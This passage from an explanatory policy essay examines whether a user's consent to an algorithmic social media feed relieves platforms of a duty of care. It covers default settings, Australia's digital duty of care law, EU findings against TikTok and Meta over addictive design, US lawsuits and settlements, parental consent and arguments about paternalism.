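The reminder was a platform campaign that nobody had asked for. A control that users choose could fail in the same way, because it also changes what they watch and therefore what the system learns. If Kerry asked for soothing videos after eleven, she might get them and stay up later watching.

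### Few people keep adjusting

Most of these tests leave out the most common outcome, that the user never touches the control. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely discover feed settings and tend to forget the ones they find. Even on platforms with custom feeds, only a small fraction of users build one. Some controls also expire. *Recommender systems need the tobacco treatment*, a forum post with instructions for escaping recommendations, describes an Instagram option that snoozes suggested posts for 30 days, so someone who never wanted to see them would have to renew it about twelve times a year.

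A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that 40% of users know about a control, half of those try it, and 30% of those who try it are still using it a year later. That leaves

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6% of users

Suppose about 6% of users keep using a control, and it cuts unwanted posts by 84% for them, as "Not interested" did in the initial TikTok test. The average cut across all users would be only about 5%. A default that cut unwanted posts by 20% for everyone would have four times the effect. The 6% figure is invented, but the default would produce a larger average cut unless nearly a quarter of users kept using the control.

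Finer controls don't remove the problem of the default, because most people's feeds will still depend on what the platform does when they don't make a choice.

### A default meant to serve users

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes changing the default. It would keep personalised ranking but require platforms, by default, to optimise it for long-term user value. It calls the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones a "false choice", and notes that chronological feeds can reward spammers because whoever posts most often appears at the top most often.

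The institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* describes this as matching outcomes to people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Users could still choose which kinds of post they want recommended or blocked, and platforms would have to follow those choices. If a platform didn't know enough about what has long-term value for minors, it would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

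The main difficulty is measuring long-term value. *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that a small group of users could study it in depth and the platform could apply their conclusions to everyone. Outside surveys would check the results by measuring whether people regret their time on the platform or feel they have lost self-control. Regret would be meaningful evidence of a problem because it goes against habit, but a lack of regret would not show much.

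Platforms would also have to run "holdout" experiments continuously, keeping some users on the old ranking for at least twelve months after each change. They would compare the two groups and publish the overall results, and an independent auditor would check the tests. The sleep reminders are a good argument for such long trials, because a company that counted only how many people received a reminder would have called the campaign a success.

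A company could also technically comply with the proposal by choosing a convenient measure of long-term value. If it defined that value as still using the app a year later, a feed optimised for engagement might score very well. The institute would therefore make platforms disclose their ranking weights, their measure of long-term value and the measures they use to assess their own product teams. The last may be the most revealing, because a team whose bonus depends on viewing time will probably find a way to increase it.

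If promoting long-term value reduced viewing time, platforms would still have the same motive as the banks to talk people out of the protective default. Some users would object too, because a feed built around their aspirations could be worthy but dull, and they should be free to leave it. But they would have started on a feed meant to serve them, whereas most people today start on one that serves the company first.

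### Controls that people have actually used

With separate controls, Kerry could have gone back to the furniture restorers and refused the crime clips. Her consent would then have covered specific kinds of posts instead of whatever the ranking produced.

Written instructions go further. If she writes "more news about break-ins in Geelong", then in Feinberg's terms she comes closer to authorising the ranking than to merely permitting it. She then bears more of the responsibility for how many such clips she sees, provided the feed follows her instruction and the instruction wasn't prompted by the software.

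None of this applies to a user who never opened the settings. Not pressing "Not interested" doesn't show that she agreed to what she was shown. A platform that says she could have pressed it is accusing her of carelessness. That may sometimes be fair, for instance if the app showed her a plain question about crime clips and she dismissed it. The accusation is weak when the button sits behind a long press and has to be pressed again for each new video. Adding controls like that makes more work for users and lets the company blame them when they don't do it.

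Even a diligent user can adjust only what she notices, and the crime clips might change Kerry's idea of the city before they bothered her. To rely on her consent to those clips, the platform should be able to show that it asked her about them and that saying no would have worked.

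## What does a platform still owe a user who has said yes?

Suppose the platform did ask Kerry about the crime clips, she said yes on a clear screen, and saying no would have worked. She has chosen her feed about as well as anyone can. Her consent doesn't settle whether the company may build the feed however it likes.

Lawmakers can follow a choice model or a duty-of-care model. In a choice model, the law makes sure that users can decide, and they then bear the results. In a duty-of-care model, the provider must act against harms it can foresee, whatever the user chose. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* describes the duty as taking "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harms". Most shops work under both models. A customer is free to buy a trampoline, but the manufacturer still has to make one that doesn't collapse.

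### Both models in one Australian law

Australian ministers presented user control and a duty of care together. In the Prime Minister's announcement, Albanese said the plan was about "giving people control", while Wells compared the duty of care to basic safety standards for cars, toys and food, which apply regardless of what the buyer chooses.

A user's age largely determines which model protects them. The Australian Government's September draft requires platforms to ensure a "safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. For adults, this means protection from a list of seriously harmful material and conduct, such as threats of violence, encouragement of suicide, and harassment intended to cause serious harm. The draft also protects children, but not adults, from harms associated with design features, which include recommenders, endless feeds and view counts on posts. On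 social media, these features must not operate for children under 16.

Kerry's consent therefore does little to reduce the platform's duties. The platform has to act against threats to the councillor whichever feed Kerry uses. Kerry's lost evenings, the cancer videos and her fear of the city come from lawful posts and the design of the feed. The draft gives adults little protection against those harms beyond some control over their feeds, so Kerry had little to give up.

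The two models overlap most clearly for users aged 16 and 17, who can choose the recommended feed themselves but still count as children. If Kerry's 17-year-old niece opts in, the platform must still protect her from harm the recommender causes. Most of that protection ends on her eighteenth birthday, even though her feed and habits haven't changed.

The duty's only exception based on consent is for lawful communications "occurring in private solely between consenting adults", which doesn't help a platform with a public feed. But the platform could argue that the user's choice is relevant to what is reasonably practicable. In deciding that, it may weigh "all relevant matters", including how likely and serious the harm is, what the company knows or ought to know, and what prevention would cost.

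An invented example shows how much that argument could matter if the duty covered adults' sleep. Suppose that turning off autoplay after midnight would cost a platform A$4 million a year and spare 20,000 users an average of A$150 each in lost sleep and missed work. The cost exceeds the A$3 million benefit, but not grossly, and gross disproportion is one of the factors for companies to consider under the draft. A regulator might well expect the change. If the platform could leave out the 15,000 users who had opted in, the benefit would fall to A$750,000, and the cost would be more than five times as large. A company could then shrink its duties by getting more users to opt in. The draft has no provision for leaving out users who agreed.

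Another requirement may do more for adults. Providers must assess all reasonably foreseeable risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could add new ones. They must then take effective measures as necessary. A platform that planned to quadruple the weight on replies would presumably have to assess the risks first. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, notes that the obligation could extend to any type of risk, but says it is unlikely to cover risks to democracy or media freedom in practice because the definition of a safe environment is so narrow.

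Parliament went further than the draft. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that platforms must assess the risks of addictive design, such as endless scrolling and popularity meters, and that individuals or groups will be able to sue platforms that breach their duty. If Kerry sued over her lost sleep, the company would surely reply that she chose the feed. But a court would first have to decide whether the duty covers that kind of harm to an adult.

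### Europe's cases against addictive design

European law gives adults more protection. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, and to assess and reduce serious risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing whichever feed those users have chosen.

The European Commission applied these rules to TikTok on 6 February 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. In its preliminary view, TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, including children and vulnerable adults. According to IT-Online, the Commission reasoned that by constantly "rewarding" people with new content, the features fuel the urge to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode", which may reduce self-control.

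This resembles the two-system model, in which a user keeps watching before she has considered leaving. The experiments on time limits support the claim that many people use these apps more than they intend to, but the experiments didn't measure anything in the brain or isolate the effect of autoplay.

TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission thought the tools were too easy to dismiss and the controls required too much time and skill from parents. So TikTok couldn't meet its duty just by giving users a way to protect themselves. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. TikTok told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" and that it would challenge them by every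 available means.

The Commission issued similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. The companies named in the February and July findings have a right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If it decides against a company, it could fine that company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for Meta.

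In November the Commission shifted its focus from how long TikTok keeps people watching to what it shows them. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted changes because of a "rabbit hole effect", in which the algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called these findings "fundamentally inaccurate", but it risks a fine if it doesn't change the feed.

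The remedy for Meta is a change of default. If users can turn autoplay back on, people who enjoy it will lose very little. But Meta would have the same motive as the American banks to talk users into switching it on, so the Commission would have to regulate how Meta asks them as well as the setting. Disabling a feature outright avoids that problem but takes it away from people who want it.

A separate autoplay setting would at least make Kerry's consent more specific. When she chose recommendations, she agreed to let software pick her videos, but not to let it start the next one before she had decided to watch it.

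### Duties a buyer can't sign away

A platform could still argue that Kerry assumed the risk. American courts often enforce waivers signed before a parachute jump, but they are much less willing to let manufacturers use waivers to escape responsibility for dangerous products.

Helen Henningsen crashed after the steering failed on her nearly new Plymouth. Her husband had signed an order form with small print that limited the manufacturer's responsibility to replacing defective parts. In 1960 the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let the manufacturer rely on that limit. The American Law Institute later set out a general rule that a buyer's waiver doesn't defeat an otherwise valid claim that a new product injured someone.

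Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader can't use a contract or notice to exclude liability for death or injury resulting from negligence, and agreeing to such a term doesn't by itself mean that the customer accepted the risk. This is close to the distinction between formal consent and a considered decision.

Such rules make practical sense because buyers can't inspect a steering system, and the manufacturer can usually fix a fault far more cheaply than its customers can avoid the resulting accidents. If waivers were enforceable, every manufacturer would have a reason to add one to its contracts, and buyers would soon have no safer terms to choose.

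Choice still matters in product law. A cook who cuts a finger has no claim just because the knife was sharp, since sharpness is what the cook paid for. In many American states, a jury can also reduce the damages of someone who used a product carelessly, so consent to a danger may reduce a claim without ending it. For example, a person with losses of $10,000 who was 30% to blame would receive $7,000.

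When Americans sue over a product's design, courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A court asking this about Kerry's feed would look less at the button she pressed than at what the company could have built. Her lost evenings are partly like a cut from a sharp knife, since she wanted an absorbing feed. The cancer videos are more like faulty steering, because nobody opts in to recommendations in order to lose sleep over a disease. The platform could probably have limited a run of such videos without showing her any fewer upholstery videos.

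But courts developed these rules mainly for bodily injuries from physical goods. An evening wasted on furniture videos is not a bodily injury, and lawyers still dispute whether a feed counts as a product.

### American lawsuits over compulsive design

An American plaintiff also has to get past Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's posts. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge handling a large group of lawsuits against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, allowed a claim that the apps lacked tools to help users limit their own time. But she held that Section 230 barred product-defect claims over endless feeds and engagement algorithms. At that stage, it was easier to sue a platform for failing to offer users a choice than for the design of its feed.

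The companies have since lost or settled several cases. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed platforms dangerous for young people, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reported in May that Meta had settled with a school district before what would have been the first such trial. The district alleged that social media addiction had disrupted learning and forced schools to spend heavily on a mental health crisis.

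In August, Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 states and end a trial in Oakland. Ortutay and Chan (2026) reported a $17 billion settlement, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put it at up to $18 billion and noted that the deal still needed the court's approval. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), an independent auditor would review compliance and most obligations would last ten years. Only the participating governments and the courts could enforce these obligations, so a teenager whom Meta failed to protect would gain no new right to sue.

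None of these cases tested whether an adult's consent excuses a platform. Children have limited power to accept risks, and the states and school districts never opted in. Like the councillor, they complained of harms caused by other people's use of the apps. The March verdict is therefore little guide to the case of a 41-year-old who had chosen the feed on a clear opt-in screen, and her case would be much harder to win.

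### Can a parent say yes for a child?

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, are based on children's limited capacity to consent. They prohibit platforms from giving under-18s a personalised "addictive feed" unless a parent agrees, but children can still see posts from accounts they follow. The New York restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published proposed rules in September 2025.

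NetChoice, a trade group that represents several large platforms, challenged the California law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the restrictions on feeds but blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default. The judges thought that whether a feed expresses a company's own views depends on how that feed works, so a trade group couldn't argue the point for all its members. Google, Meta and TikTok brought their own challenges that November.

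Lawmakers and negotiators elsewhere have taken different approaches to who can consent. People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes an Irish bill that would ban recommender algorithms on video-sharing platforms for under-18s and anyone of unknown age. Adults would get feeds based on profiling only if they opted in. Meta's settlement includes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026). But TechSpot reports that Meta wouldn't have to turn off recommendations for teenagers by default.

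| Measure | If nobody acts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California laws | No personalised feed | A parent |
| Irish bill | No recommended feed | Nobody until the child is 18 |
| Meta settlement, choice of feed | Recommended feed | The teenager or a parent |
| Meta settlement, time limit | Two hours a day | A parent |

Under the settlement, the protective time limit is on by default but the protective feed is not, and a parent must act to change either setting. If the parent does nothing, the child gets two hours of recommendations.

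A parent's consent for a child has different limits from an adult's consent for herself. Kerry may trade sleep for furniture videos because the sleep is hers. A parent is supposed to decide for the child's good, so she has authority to allow an activity but less authority to excuse whoever runs it. In 2006 the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a waiver that a mother had signed before her 12-year-old son broke his leg at a commercial skate park. It held that she could not give up his right to sue for negligence, though some other states enforce such waivers.

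By the same reasoning, a mother could allow her son to use a recommended feed without allowing the platform to be careless in how it ranks the posts he sees. Her permission is useful if she knows him well enough to notice, for instance, that he sleeps badly, but she probably sees less of his feed than he does. She may also agree because all his classmates already have recommendations, the same trap that keeps students on TikTok. A platform that can't persuade parents directly can also ask their children to persuade them.

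### The case for leaving adults alone

Treating Kerry like that boy would insult her. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for her own good. Adults usually know their own circumstances better than officials do. They also learn to judge by making choices, including bad ones.

The evidence on overuse gives this argument some support. In the experiment on phone limits, many participants lost little time to self-control problems or didn't want to change their phone use. A compulsory pause would interrupt all of these people every night to help others. Kerry could be one of them, and an official who saw only her viewing time couldn't tell whether she was hooked or enjoying a new hobby.

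Feinberg's objection applies even if Kerry doesn't know what is best for her. He compares a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A country may not invade its neighbour just because it would govern better, and nobody may run Kerry's evenings just because they would spend them better. Feinberg accepts what he calls soft paternalism, which lets others intervene when a choice is not voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. If Kerry has chosen calmly and knows the risks, soft paternalism no longer justifies intervening.

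A broad duty of care could also make the choice meaningless. If a company must prevent every foreseeable loss of sleep, it will make its recommended feed duller for everyone, including those who knew the risks and wanted it anyway. Kerry would still see two buttons, but she wouldn't know what the company's lawyers had removed from the recommended feed.

Critics of further duties can reasonably say that soft paternalism supports only better screens, honest information and limits that people choose for themselves. Its supporters can answer that Kerry's decision to keep watching at half past midnight is much less voluntary than her choice of feed. That would justify a brief pause, but not deciding for her afterwards that she had seen enough.

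### Free speech and the Australian plan

Australia's opposition fought the bill on free-speech grounds, but the House passed it by 97 votes to 43 and the Senate by 36 to 23 (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if the conservatives win in 2028.

The Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* objected that the draft gave the communications minister too much power and had inadequate safeguards for speech and journalism. This was a fair reading. The minister could add to the list of seriously harmful material by legislative instrument, after seeking the eSafety Commissioner's advice. The draft included cost and privacy among the matters companies had to weigh, but not free expression.

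Vague duties can restrict speech even if no minister abuses them. The law firm Mallesons warned of a possible chilling effect. *Duty of choice* (First Principles Policy, 2026) reports a similar argument by Sinclair Davidson that sweeping, ill-defined duties push companies to remove too much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform can't tell which two of 100 borderline posts are seriously harmful. Each post earns it $5, and each harmful one that stays up brings an expected penalty of $1,000. Leaving all 100 up would earn $500 but bring $2,000 in expected penalties, so the platform does better by removing them all, including 98 lawful posts. The writers of those 98 posts lose an audience, though they did nothing wrong and may never find out why.

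Davidson also considers the feed choice redundant, because most platforms already have a Following tab and the minister concedes that most users will stay with the algorithm. But Davidson underrates the difference between a tab and a setting that lasts, which the Dutch court had to order Meta to provide.

American officials also objected to the choice model, and Smalley quotes the US embassy's concern about "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". Albanese replied that Australians would decide what they see "rather than someone in the United States". His reply is a good answer about the feed notification, which lets everyone keep recommendations, but it doesn't address the worry about the duty of care, because users can't choose to see what a cautious company has removed.

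Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*, reported in October that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and the commentator Michael Shellenberger had separately opposed parts of the plan. Mosseri has long defended ranking as a service to users. He wrote in 2021 that by 2016, before Instagram introduced its ranked feed, people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, including almost half of those from close connections. This is a real drawback of chronological order and a good reason to let people choose ranking. But a platform could put close friends first without autoplay or long runs of frightening videos, so this drawback isn't much of an argument against a duty of care.

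Shellenberger has campaigned for years against what he calls the "censorship industrial complex", in which governments and researchers press platforms to suppress lawful opinions. Anyone who shares that concern has more reason to fear the minister's power to define harmful material than the feed notification. A rule about endless scrolling also threatens speech much less than a rule about ideas, because it applies equally to people of all views.

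The US Constitution may protect some feeds as speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, but it left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A company that insists its feed simply gives users what they want therefore makes it harder to present that feed as its own message.

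### Restricting the seller instead of the user

A law that makes Meta turn off autoplay doesn't punish users for watching videos all night, so supporters of a duty of care can say they are regulating what a company may sell rather than how adults may live. Car makers must fit brakes even though some buyers would accept a discount to go without them, and few people see this as an attack on drivers' freedom.

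Mill thought the state could require warning labels on poisons. He also called alcohol sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness a real evil, which justified restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. A platform that earns more when users stay up later has a similar interest. But Mill opposed taxing alcohol just to make it harder to buy, because he thought such a tax differed from prohibition only in degree.

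Wells mixed the two kinds of rule after the vote, when she called the law a reform "in the vein of compulsory seatbelts". One seatbelt law makes manufacturers fit belts but leaves drivers to choose whether to wear them, and another fines drivers who don't. Most of the duties on platforms resemble the rule for manufacturers.

The answer is weaker when a restriction on the seller leaves the user with no way to get what she wants. Gerald Dworkin pointed out in 1972 that a ban on making cigarettes would restrict manufacturers in order to protect smokers, who could protect themselves by not smoking. He called this impure paternalism, and thought it hypocritical to defend such a ban as if it were a rule against polluting other people's air. Banning personalised feeds for adults would be similar, because Kerry would lose the upholsterers even though she would not be fined.

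It matters whether an adult who wants a feature can still get it. If autoplay is off by default, she can turn it on, though Meta shouldn't nag everyone else into doing the same. If a platform must test changes to its ranking before releasing them, she loses at most a little novelty. A limit on runs of frightening health videos would barely affect her, and she could ask for more of them if she were researching a disease.

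Kerry's consent doesn't release the company from these duties, because she had no reason to waive them. A patient who agrees to surgery is still owed a clean scalpel. Similarly, Kerry can accept an absorbing feed and still expect the company to act on dangers it has found in its own tests, tell her about those it can't remove, and ask again before making the feed substantially riskier. The company can do all this without deciding how she should spend her evenings.

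Endless scrolling is harder to address because some people enjoy the same quality that others can't resist. Better brakes make a car safer for every driver, but a feed that stops after forty minutes helps one user get to bed and annoys another who was enjoying it. A stop that is easy to dismiss will do little for the first user, while one that is hard to dismiss takes away something the second freely chose, even though the law restricts only the company.
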